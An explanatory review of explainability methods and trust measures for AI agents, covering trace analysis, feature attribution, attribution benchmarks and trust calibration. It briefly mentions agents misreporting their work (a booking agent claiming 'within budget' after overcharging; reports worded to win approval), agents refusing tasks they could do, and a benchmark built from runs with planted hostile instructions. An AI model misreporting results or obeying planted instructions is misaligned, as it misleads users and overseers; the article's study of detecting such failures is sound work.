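# Explainability tools and trust metrics for AI agents: what they measure and how far users rely on them

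## What it means to explain an agent and to trust it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions such as running a command or opening a web page and reacting to the results. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Developers connect the model to tools so that it can search a database, edit a file or charge a card. Explainability tools are meant to show people what an agent did and why. Trust metrics measure how much people believe in the agent and how much they act on its work.

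Explainability and trust are linked by the hope that a good enough explanation will let a person tell when to accept an agent's work. An explanation may also just make the person more confident, whatever the quality of the work, and it can take some effort to find out which has happened. Both lines of research are older than today's agents. Explainable AI (XAI) developed around models that make one prediction at a time, and the study of trust in machines began with autopilots and factory controllers.

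### One run, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a Tuesday flight to Thursday, keep an aisle seat and spend no more than $100 extra. A short run by the agent might go like this.

| Step | State (what the agent has to go on) | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The traveller's request | Open the booking | Tuesday 9:40, seat 14C, a 40-dollar fee for any change |
| 1 | The request, the flight, the seat | Search Thursday's flights | A 9:40 flight, aisle seats free, fare 85 dollars higher |
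| 2 | The request, the Thursday flight at 85 dollars extra | Change the booking | Confirmed, seat 12C, card charged 125 dollars |
| 3 | The confirmed booking | Stop and report | |

The agent then reports a Thursday flight, an aisle seat and a cost within budget. The traveller has paid 25 dollars too much.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run of this sort as a trajectory:

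τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes (including tool calls), and o is the observation it receives. The loop repeats until the final state s_T, which is s₃ in the flight example. The execution trace is the software's log of the messages, tool calls, tool outputs and errors during this loop. The trace can differ from the trajectory because the log may leave out part of the state.

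Older explanation methods start from a simpler picture, y = f(x), and explain why a model gave one output for one input. For the action at step 2, the explanation is that the fare difference, 85, was below the limit, 100. This is correct but unhelpful, because the error was the loss of the 40-dollar fee between s₀ and s₁. A method that weighs the parts of an input can't give weight to a fee that is missing from it. Each action looks reasonable given the state it started from, even though the run as a whole is wrong.

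The useful question about an agent is usually why a particular run went wrong, and at which step. Chaduvula and colleagues therefore conclude that an explanation has to cover the whole trajectory, because a run succeeds or fails as a whole. They also conclude that it has to draw on tool calls, state changes, retrieved documents and feedback from the environment, whereas older methods needed only the features of a single input.

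*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most research on trust concerns systems that recommend or inform. When an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge both whether the output is correct and whether the agent should have acted at all. Mistaken actions can also be harder to undo. A traveller can ignore a bad flight recommendation but may be unable to reverse a booking that an agent has already charged to their card.

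### Who wants an explanation, and for what decision

The traveller must decide before step 2 whether to approve the change or stop it, and at the end whether to accept the result or dispute it. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists what a user needs to learn for such decisions: what the agent can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it reached the goal, and what else it changed along the way. For the flight, one line showing the total price before payment would have been enough.

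More detail doesn't always help the user. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, observe that ChatGPT's agent mode displays more steps than users can review, which may make them less inclined to oversee the agent. They would prefer an interface that highlights the parts of the work most likely to go wrong. Approval requests can also give users too little information. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, notes that several coding agents ask users to allow or refuse commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available. A user can satisfy this kind of oversight by clicking "allow" without understanding the command.

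The operator, here the travel company that deploys the agent and is responsible for how it runs, cares more about the agent's overall pattern of behaviour than about one traveller, because it must decide whether the agent should keep charging cards without asking. The developer has to repair the system, and so needs to know at which step the fee disappeared and have some idea why. Developers are the best served of these groups. According to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026), existing work on traces mostly aims at debugging, monitoring and failure analysis, and does little for end users, deployers or regulators.

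An auditor who reviews the booking later has to decide whether the agent dropped the fee, the airline's system displayed it badly, or the traveller approved a price of 125 dollars. The auditor needs a record that an outsider can examine, and Lumbroso grades the reasons in such a record by how much examination they permit. A legible reason can be read by a third party. A contestable reason includes whatever would overturn it. A verifiable reason can be checked against what the agent does. "Within budget" is legible. "Within budget, because the fare difference of 85 dollars is the only charge" is also contestable, and in this case the booking record would overturn it.

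### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two easily confused properties of an explanation: plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For agents, faithfulness also includes whether the account matches what happened. The closing message about the flight does not, and anyone who finds the 125-dollar charge in the trace can see the discrepancy.

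It is harder to check whether an explanation gives the real cause of a model's answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a language model judging whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw-in" is (A) implausible or (B) plausible. The model picks B and explains that throw-ins are a common feature of football. When the options are swapped, it picks B again, which now means "implausible", and explains that midfielders like Silva don't typically take throw-ins. Each explanation seems acceptable on its own, but together they suggest that the order of the options strongly influenced the answer, which neither explanation mentions.

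An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If a stray comma determined a model's answer, a faithful heat map (a display that shades each part of the text by its weight in the decision) would highlight the comma, and most readers would probably conclude that the heat map was faulty.

Nobody can establish that an explanation is faithful by reading it and finding it sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness this way would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility. Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider strict faithfulness an unrealistic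 standard, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will depart from it somewhere. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

One of their thought experiments involves a heat map that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing, reject more of the wrong answers and do better at their task. Yet none of the heat maps would accurately describe the model's reasoning. An explanation can therefore help people sort good work from bad without being faithful, so better results don't show that a tool's explanations are faithful. I also see no guarantee that a faithful explanation will be useful, since it may be too long or too strange for anybody to use.

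An explanation is dangerous when it is convincing but misleading. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons for the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues worry that demand for user-friendly interfaces pushes developers towards such explanations, because users notice plausibility.

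Agents' summaries of their own work raise the same difficulty. Lumbroso imagines two coding agents that report, in identical words, that they resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. One report is a true account, and the other is wording that happens to win approval. It helps if the agent also states the condition behind its choice, for example that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists. The agent could state a false condition, but a reviewer can check it against the files.

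### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Everyday speech blurs the differences between trustworthiness, trust and reliance. An agent's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs a given task within the limits set for it. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which remains a standard reference, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (for them a machine or a person) will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the agent's booking, approving a charge, or handing over the next task without redoing the agent's work.

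Lee and See describe trust as part of a sequence from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and other factors can intervene at each stage. A traveller may trust the agent but still rebook by hand because typing out the request would take longer. Another may distrust it but accept its booking because check-in closes in ten minutes. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses the second case as "reliance without trust".

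Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, found that researchers used the word "trust" for both a questionnaire score and the share of a machine's predictions that people followed. Someone who has only one of these measures may wrongly assume that people who say they trust a system will use it, or that people who use it trust it.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people trust an AI system to keep to some contract, and that any discussion of trust should make the contract explicit. The traveller's contract has several clauses (the right day, an aisle seat, the spending limit), and the traveller could reasonably trust the agent on the first two and check the third. Jacovi and colleagues add that trust requires risk: the user must believe that an outcome they don't want is possible. For software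 agents, *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) similarly ties trust to who relies on the agent, under what conditions, and what happens if it fails.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues show what an explanation could do at its best by comparing two hypothetical models that are each right half the time. One errs at random, and the other errs in a pattern that an explanation reveals. The explanation doesn't make the second model more accurate, but it lets users tell which of its answers to accept.

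### Calibration, and why more trust is not the aim

The idea of matching trust to a machine's abilities comes from research on automation in cockpits, on ships and in factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation poorly. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often caused by false alarms. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance.

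Lee and See open with examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the plane. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and ran aground because the crew did not intervene. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

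They define calibration as how closely a person's trust matches the automation's capabilities. Trust above capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They add two properties that matter for agents, whose abilities vary widely from task to task. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A user who feels much the same about an agent that nearly always succeeds and one that often fails has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A traveller with high specificity trusts the agent's flight search but doubts its arithmetic, especially on a fare with unusual fees.

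Users can accept an agent's decisions at the same rate as the agent is right and still accept the wrong ones. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 bookings right, and a customer accepts 80 of them at random. The customer can expect to accept about 16 of the 20 bad bookings and reject about 16 of the 80 good ones. Accepting all 100 would produce more correct decisions and require no judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore look for reliance that distinguishes right advice from wrong in each case. Overreliance is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. The formulas for measuring them differ in what they count.

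Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". A feature that raises trust in every situation will reduce disuse but increase misuse, so whether it helps depends on how often the machine fails and how serious the failures are. Lee and See add that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better, if people can understand it well enough to know when to rely on it.

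In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that calibration presupposes somebody who can say whether the AI's output was correct. They describe a hiker who asks a decision tool for the shorter path, gets the right answer, and is hurt on wet ground in a storm. The tool was trustworthy about distance, but distance was perhaps the wrong thing to ask about. The objection is strong for open-ended requests such as planning a holiday, where the user's wishes may change as the plan takes shape. It is much weaker for the 100-dollar limit, which the agent either kept or broke, and many of the tasks people delegate to agents include requirements that can be checked in this way.

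Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Most explanations of agents describe process, while confidence figures concern performance. Five kinds of explanation are in use or under study, and they are based on quite different material.

| Kind of explanation | What it takes as input | A question it can answer |
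|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | One output of the model and the input that led to it | Which parts of the input counted most towards this action? |
| Execution trace | The log of messages, tool calls, tool outputs and errors | What happened, and at which step did the run depart from the request? |
| The agent's own account | Text the model writes during the run or after it | What reasons does the agent give for an action? |
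| Readings of the model's internals | The numerical activity inside the model as it computes | What information was present in the model, or in use, at this point? |
| Confidence figures | The agent's stated chance of success, set against past results | How likely is this piece of work to be right? |

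## Feature attribution applied to an agent's choices

Feature attribution scores how much each part of a model's input contributed to one output. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017, when that output was typically a label for a document or a photograph. Both change the input and record how the output changes, so neither needs access to the model's internals. An agent's output at any step is an action, and its input is everything it has read and done so far. Attribution therefore takes more computation, and the scores are harder to interpret.

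### LIME

A complex model can behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input, much as a curve looks straight up close. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea. To explain why a classifier gave a text its label, LIME goes through four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
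2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the output.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. Fit a weighted sum of word scores to the recorded outputs, allowing only a small number of words. Those scores are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of its data that could not be detected from its accuracy alone. Anyone shown the words could see the problem, because recognizing them as irrelevant takes only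 everyday knowledge.

LIME can attribute a prediction only to features it can remove. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no single patch of the picture explains the label. LIME also fits a linear model, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the input. This is a concern for agents because an action often depends on two facts together, such as a late parcel and a policy that allows refunds for late parcels.

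### SHAP and the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their answer to combined effects from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players who contributed to it. In SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

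F is the full set of features, S is any subset that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change from adding i, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

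Suppose a customer-service agent can call a refund tool. Feature A is a stored note that past refunds earned high ratings, and feature B is a customer's message about a late parcel. The agent chooses the refund tool with probability 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
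| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two scores add up to 0.8, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature get a score of zero, and that a feature's score never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They prove that, among explanations that add up feature scores, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME with its usual settings doesn't meet all three, but a different choice of weights in its third step makes it estimate Shapley values.

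The Shapley scores add up to the total change in probability, but they don't show how much of it comes from interaction between features. In the example, A and B together raise the probability by 0.3 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits that extra 0.3 equally between them. A second agent, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.9, has no interaction between its features, yet A again scores 0.55 and B 0.25. If the operator deletes the stored note, the first agent's refund probability drops to 0.2 and the second's only to 0.35, a difference that nobody could predict from the scores.

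Another difficulty is the amount of computation required. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets to try, so a history of 40 messages and tool outputs has more than a trillion. *AgentSHAP* (2025) reduces the number by treating each of an agent's tools as one feature. It runs the agent with all its tools, then with various subsets, and scores each tool by how similar in meaning the resulting answers are to the original. For eight tools, random sampling cuts the 256 possible subsets to about 130. Since the answers are compared with the agent's own full-tool answer, a tool that leads the agent to a wrong answer can presumably still score well.

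It is also unclear what it means to remove a feature from an agent's history. SHAP handles a missing feature by averaging over values it might have taken. Lundberg and Lee note that a common shortcut treats the features as independent, but features in an agent's history seldom are. For example, deleting a search query but keeping its results gives the model a history that could never have occurred.

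### Earlier tools for game-playing agents

Before language models, researchers mostly tried to explain agents that played video games or steered simulated vehicles and robots. These agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that followed. Three kinds of explanation were popular.

Saliency maps are heat maps laid over the game screen. A typical method blurs one region at a time and colours it by how much the agent's choice changes. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the maps highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this by moving the tunnel, and the bright patch did not reliably follow it. In another game, Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Changing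 that score made the agent play worse, to differing degrees, but the maps stayed much the same. The study also found no real link between an enemy's brightness on the map and its distance from the player.

Before running these tests, Atrey and colleagues surveyed the literature and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence. They advise using the maps to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses some other way, which seems right for heat maps over text as well.

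Reward decomposition splits Q(s,a), the total future reward an agent expects after action a in state s, into a sum over reward types c, such as "enemy damaged" or "ally damaged": Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a). A viewer sees one bar per type for each available action. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, gave 124 people without AI training saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither while an agent played a simple strategy game. People who had both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than people who had neither. The eight participants who noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking enemies had all seen the bars. But at three of the 14 points where participants had to predict the agent's next move, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people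 with both complained that there was too much to take in.

A policy summary shows selected moments from many games. According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm ranks each state by I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), the gap between the best and worst available actions, and keeps the states where a wrong move would do the most harm. It also includes the steps before and after each one, which, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), give the viewer context. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), reward bars helped people work out what an agent preferred, but adding HIGHLIGHTS clips brought no overall improvement.

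Reward bars and HIGHLIGHTS both need a numerical forecast for every available action, which an agent built on a language model doesn't normally produce. The idea of showing only the moments that matter is still used in tools for searching and summarising traces, which select those moments by other methods.

### The Vector Institute study

Chaduvula and colleagues, most of them at the Vector Institute in Toronto, studied both the older methods and the newer kind of agent. They first tested the methods in their usual setting, on classifiers that sorted job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the ranking of important words stayed the same, using a rank correlation in which 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.86 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. These figures measure stability,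 which is weaker than faithfulness because a method can produce the same misleading ranking every time.

They then collected execution traces from two benchmarks. In 50 airline-service tasks, an agent running OpenAI's o4-mini searched for, rebooked and cancelled flights. In 33 web-assistance tasks, an agent running GPT-4.1 browsed for information. GPT-5 read each trace, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked which of six kinds of fault it contained. The results for the airline runs were as follows.

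| Fault marked by the judge | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs | Success rate with the fault | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the state | 53% | 19% | 37.5% | 73.5% |
| Departing from the user's intent | 63% | 42% | 52% | 72% |
| Departing from the plan | 21% | 13% | 50% | 64% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 26% | 29% | 64% | 61% |
| Not noticing or recovering from errors | 68% | 68% | 62% | 62.5% |
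| Calling a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% | 70% | 57% |

In the flight example, the agent lost track of the state when a 40-dollar fee dropped out between two steps. This fault best separates failed runs from successful ones. The paper's abstract reports a 49% reduction in the probability of success, which is a relative fall. In absolute terms, the probability drops 36 percentage points, from 73.5% to 37.5%. "Reduction" is a strong word for a correlation, because harder tasks could produce both more lost details and more failures. Incorrect tool calls, by contrast, were more common in successful runs. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these are mostly small slips from which the agent recovers.

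The paper's percentages for state tracking are correct only if 31 airline runs succeeded and 19 failed, with the fault in 6 of the successes and 10 of the failures, but its table of runs lists 28 successes and 22 failures. If three of the runs counted as successes were failures, the fault would have occurred in 45% to 59% of failed runs and 11% to 21% of successful ones. It would still be more common in failed runs, but with so few runs the exact percentages deserve little weight.

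The web-assistance results are weaker evidence because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. The judge marked a wrong choice of tool in 48% of the failures and in neither success. This difference could be due to chance, since if such errors were unrelated to the outcome, two runs picked at random would both be free of them more than a quarter of the time. Chaduvula and colleagues nevertheless treat a wrong choice of tool as a decisive fault.

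The last part of the study combines the two approaches. Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no labels, trained a simple statistical model to predict success from them, and used SHAP to explain that model's predictions. Departing from intent was the most influential label (0.47), followed by losing track of the state (0.42) and incorrect tool calls (0.41).

This ranking may help a developer decide what to work on first. It can't show where a particular run went wrong, because labeling discards that information. Suppose one agent forgets a fee at step 1 and another confuses two passengers at step 9. If both runs have the same labels, SHAP gives them identical scores. The scores also explain the statistical model, so they describe the agent only indirectly.

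Chaduvula and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that attribution can't reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run after the run has been reduced to six labels. They conclude more broadly that attribution can't reliably diagnose such failures, but they did not try scoring the individual messages and tool outputs in a trace.

### Tracing an action back through the run

Trajectory attribution tries to identify which earlier instruction, document, tool output or stored memory led an agent to take a particular action. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Why Behind the Action*. A customer asks for the status of a delayed parcel, and the agent issues a refund because it has a memory of high ratings after earlier refunds. A tool that looks for errors would find none, since nothing has crashed and the customer may be delighted.

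Their method has two stages. First it replays the history to the model one component at a time and records how likely the model now is to produce the action in question. Component i gets the score

gᵢ = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

and a large jump marks a likely driver. The second stage goes through the high-scoring components sentence by sentence. It measures how far the action's probability falls when one sentence is removed, and how much support that sentence gives on its own, and adds the two. In one test, a financial assistant with instructions to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800.

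Qian and colleagues tested the sentence scores on eight runs they constructed themselves. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have caused each action, and the researchers kept only those on which all five agreed. The method's top-ranked sentence was among them 94% of the time. This is a good result, but the test was easy, because readers need the least help when the cause is clear enough for five people to agree on it. The human labels also record what people think caused the action, so they are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

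*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) presents a much larger benchmark. It contains 1,351 runs from existing agent security tests, many of which plant hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. The action to be explained served the user's task in 409 runs and was unsafe in 532. In the other 410, the agent refused to do something.

Each run has a label naming the one component that was the main cause of the agent's action. Some unsafe actions also have labels for the intermediate steps through which the harmful influence spread or the agent carried out the action. A language model helped produce these labels. Software then checked formal requirements, such as that the cause came before the action, and a model reviewed whether each label made sense. Labels that failed went back to a model for repair. The paper's introduction says that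 humans verified the annotations, but its description of the procedure includes only the automatic checks. Chen and colleagues concede that some runs have other plausible explanations.

They tried two simple methods. One is the replay score that Qian and colleagues use. The other, leave-one-out, deletes a component from the full history and measures how much less likely the action becomes. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

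| Action to be explained | Replay | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Served the user's task | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal | 15% | 70% |
| All runs | 37% | 54% |

Neither method is good enough to settle an argument about what caused an action, and which one does better depends on the kind of action. The Shapley example helps to explain why they disagree. Replay adds the components in the order they arrived, so the stored note would get credit for 0.4 if it came before the customer's message and 0.7 if it came after. Leave-one-out always treats a component as the last to arrive, so it gives the note 0.7 and the message 0.4, which add up to 1.1 even though the total rise was only 0.8. The real methods use logarithms, which changes the numbers but not the problem. Averaging over all orders would remove the dependence on order but would require many more runs of the model.

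Leave-one-out is much less accurate when other components separate an action from its cause. It ranked the labelled cause of an unsafe action first 85% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but only 37% of the time when at least one other component came between them. For refusals, the rate fell from 95% to 45%. This is probably because an agent often restates an instruction in its own notes, so deleting the original changes little while the copy remains. The simple methods are weakest on long runs, where users most need help finding a cause.

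Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, object to attributing an agent's action to a single main cause. When an agent cancels a reservation, the decision to cancel may come from a company policy, while the reservation number comes from the customer's message, so the correct attribution depends on the question. Their benchmark, from September 2026, therefore pairs actions with 1,396 specific questions, such as which policy governed an action or where a value in it came from. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the labels they both checked.

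Their method uses three small open models as stand-ins, because outsiders can't access the models behind many agents. Each stand-in compares the agent's actual action with a version that lacks the detail in question, and estimates how sensitive that comparison is to each earlier part of the run. It also favours parts whose wording relates to the question. If the three disagree about the top source, another language model picks from their leading candidates. The combined system found the right source for 64.5% of the questions, against 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large commercial models they tried.

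Liu and colleagues say that their results describe the visible history, and they make no causal claim about what happened inside the model. This caution is needed because some stand-in models matched the labels better than the model that had taken the action, even though they were less likely to choose the same actions. A method can evidently do well on this benchmark by finding the text that a sensible reader would connect with the action, whether or not that text influenced the agent.

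Even a perfect attribution method would not draw attention to information the agent ignored. In the flight example, the 40-dollar fee was in the booking record at step 0 but had no influence on the decision to pay, so an accurate score for it would be close to zero. An auditor who already suspects the fee can look up its score and learn that it had little influence. A traveller who sees only the top-ranked sources will find the spending limit and the 85-dollar fare difference, which both look like good reasons to go ahead.

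## Explanations built from execution traces

Attribution omits the 40-dollar flight fee, but the fee still appears in the execution trace, in the first tool output. An explanation built from the trace can therefore include information that had no effect on the agent, provided that the software logged it and a person or program reads the log correctly.

### What a trace records and omits

Most tracing software divides a run into spans. A span records one operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool, with its timing, its status and a link to the operation that triggered it. OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software, defines how programs record and export spans. OpenInference adds conventions for recording model calls, retrieved documents and tool use in AI applications.

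A log can follow these conventions and still be almost no help in finding where a fault began. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) constructed runs in which one component picks a valid reference to the wrong record. Later steps look up the reference and update that record without any error, and only a final check exposes the mistake. Five language models were asked to name the step where the fault began. With the complete log, they were right between 34% and 97% of the time, depending on the model. With only the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry or OpenInference, all five still recognised nearly every failed run, but none found the origin more than 0.5% of the time. They almost always named the update to the wrong record, where the damage first appeared.

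Zhu and Pu chose those fields conservatively, and operators can log far more within the same standards. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected OpenInference traces that include the agent's messages and the code it wrote. Zhu and Pu's finding is best taken as a warning about sparse logs, which operators may prefer because they are cheaper to store and expose less private data.

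To see which information matters, Zhu and Pu removed one kind at a time.

| Log given to the models | Runs in which they found the origin (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 40–100% |
| Without tool inputs, outputs and state changes | 81–100% |
| Without the records that link a reference to its source | 9–66% |
| Without the content of decisions | 0% |
| Only tool data, final checks and status | 0% |

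Four of the five models did as well or better without the tool data, probably because those entries drew their attention to later events. The models did need the content of decisions, but the faults in this test were planted and all depended on a bad decision. On 218 traces of naturally occurring failures, the same models found the labelled step only 10% to 24% of the time, even with the content left in.

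Sometimes a log doesn't contain enough information to show where a fault began, and a careful reader should then decline to answer. Zhu and Pu made pairs of runs whose logs looked identical but whose faults had different origins. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 88% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 13%. Instructing the models to rule out the alternatives first lowered the rate to 39% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 5, but made no difference for DeepSeek or Qwen. An auditor who asks a model where a run went wrong may therefore get a definite answer that the log doesn't support.

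The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and deployers can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments, agreed in 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. For most systems, the Act states the purpose of the logs but not the fields they must contain, so a compliant log may still lack the content of decisions.

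### Replaying and searching traces

Replay can mean stepping through a recorded run on screen. It can also mean executing the recorded actions again, perhaps with one of them changed, to see what happens. The second kind needs an environment that can be reset, such as a test database but not an airline's live booking system.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used replay to find the decisive step in failed runs on a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. They first ran the correct actions on a fresh database to get the target state. They then searched the agent's own database changes for the earliest one after which the correct actions could no longer reach that state. In the flight example this is step 2, when the agent pays. A developer would want to look earlier, at the point where the fee dropped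 out.

Only 66 of the 596 failed runs had a decisive step of this kind. In the other 530, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still achievable, so no particular step can be blamed for the failure. The agent was weak, succeeding in only 64 of 660 runs, and a stronger one might fail in other ways.

Operators with thousands of runs need to search them before they can replay any. A single transcript (the readable text of a trace) can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce built Docent for this problem. In the current version, described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a language model reads each transcript separately and answers a written question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and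 why. A further step groups the answers by root cause. The user can repeat the grouping until each category is specific enough for a developer to act on.

Such a search can correct a misreading of a test score. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. A profile of Transluce published by 3Blue1Brown attributes the drop to time-outs, which Docent found in 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. A developer would respond differently to time-outs than to a loss of skill.

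Inspect Scout, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses "scanners" to do similar work. One scanner looks for runs in which the model refused a task it could do. All these tools use a language model to read the transcripts, so their results depend on how well that model judges each one.

### Finding the step where a run failed

Deshpande and colleagues at Patronus AI produced an early test of that judgement. Four annotators with experience of software debugging marked 841 errors in 148 traces, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each trace. Each error has a location, a category, a description and a rating of its impact. The traces came from two benchmarks, GAIA (questions that require web research) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). In one trace, the agent wrote that it would hand a task to a search agent, but its code only printed the task on the screen.

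GAIA traces average about 287,000 tokens, and the longest has 7.5 million. The SWE-bench traces were too long for three of the eight models tested in 2025 to process. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and category of 18% of errors on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. Nearly all the models scored zero at recognising failures to retain context or instructions, such as the lost fee.

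Newer systems do better on TRAIL. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested Sauron, a verifier that investigates a trace through a series of limited queries, while simpler judges read the whole trace in one or two calls. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron beat the best simpler judge on the GAIA traces by 18 points on location and 19 on location and category together, but it cost two to three times as much as the simpler judges. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, it still beat them and cost about half as much as they did. This suggests that how a model reads a trace matters at least as much as which model is used.

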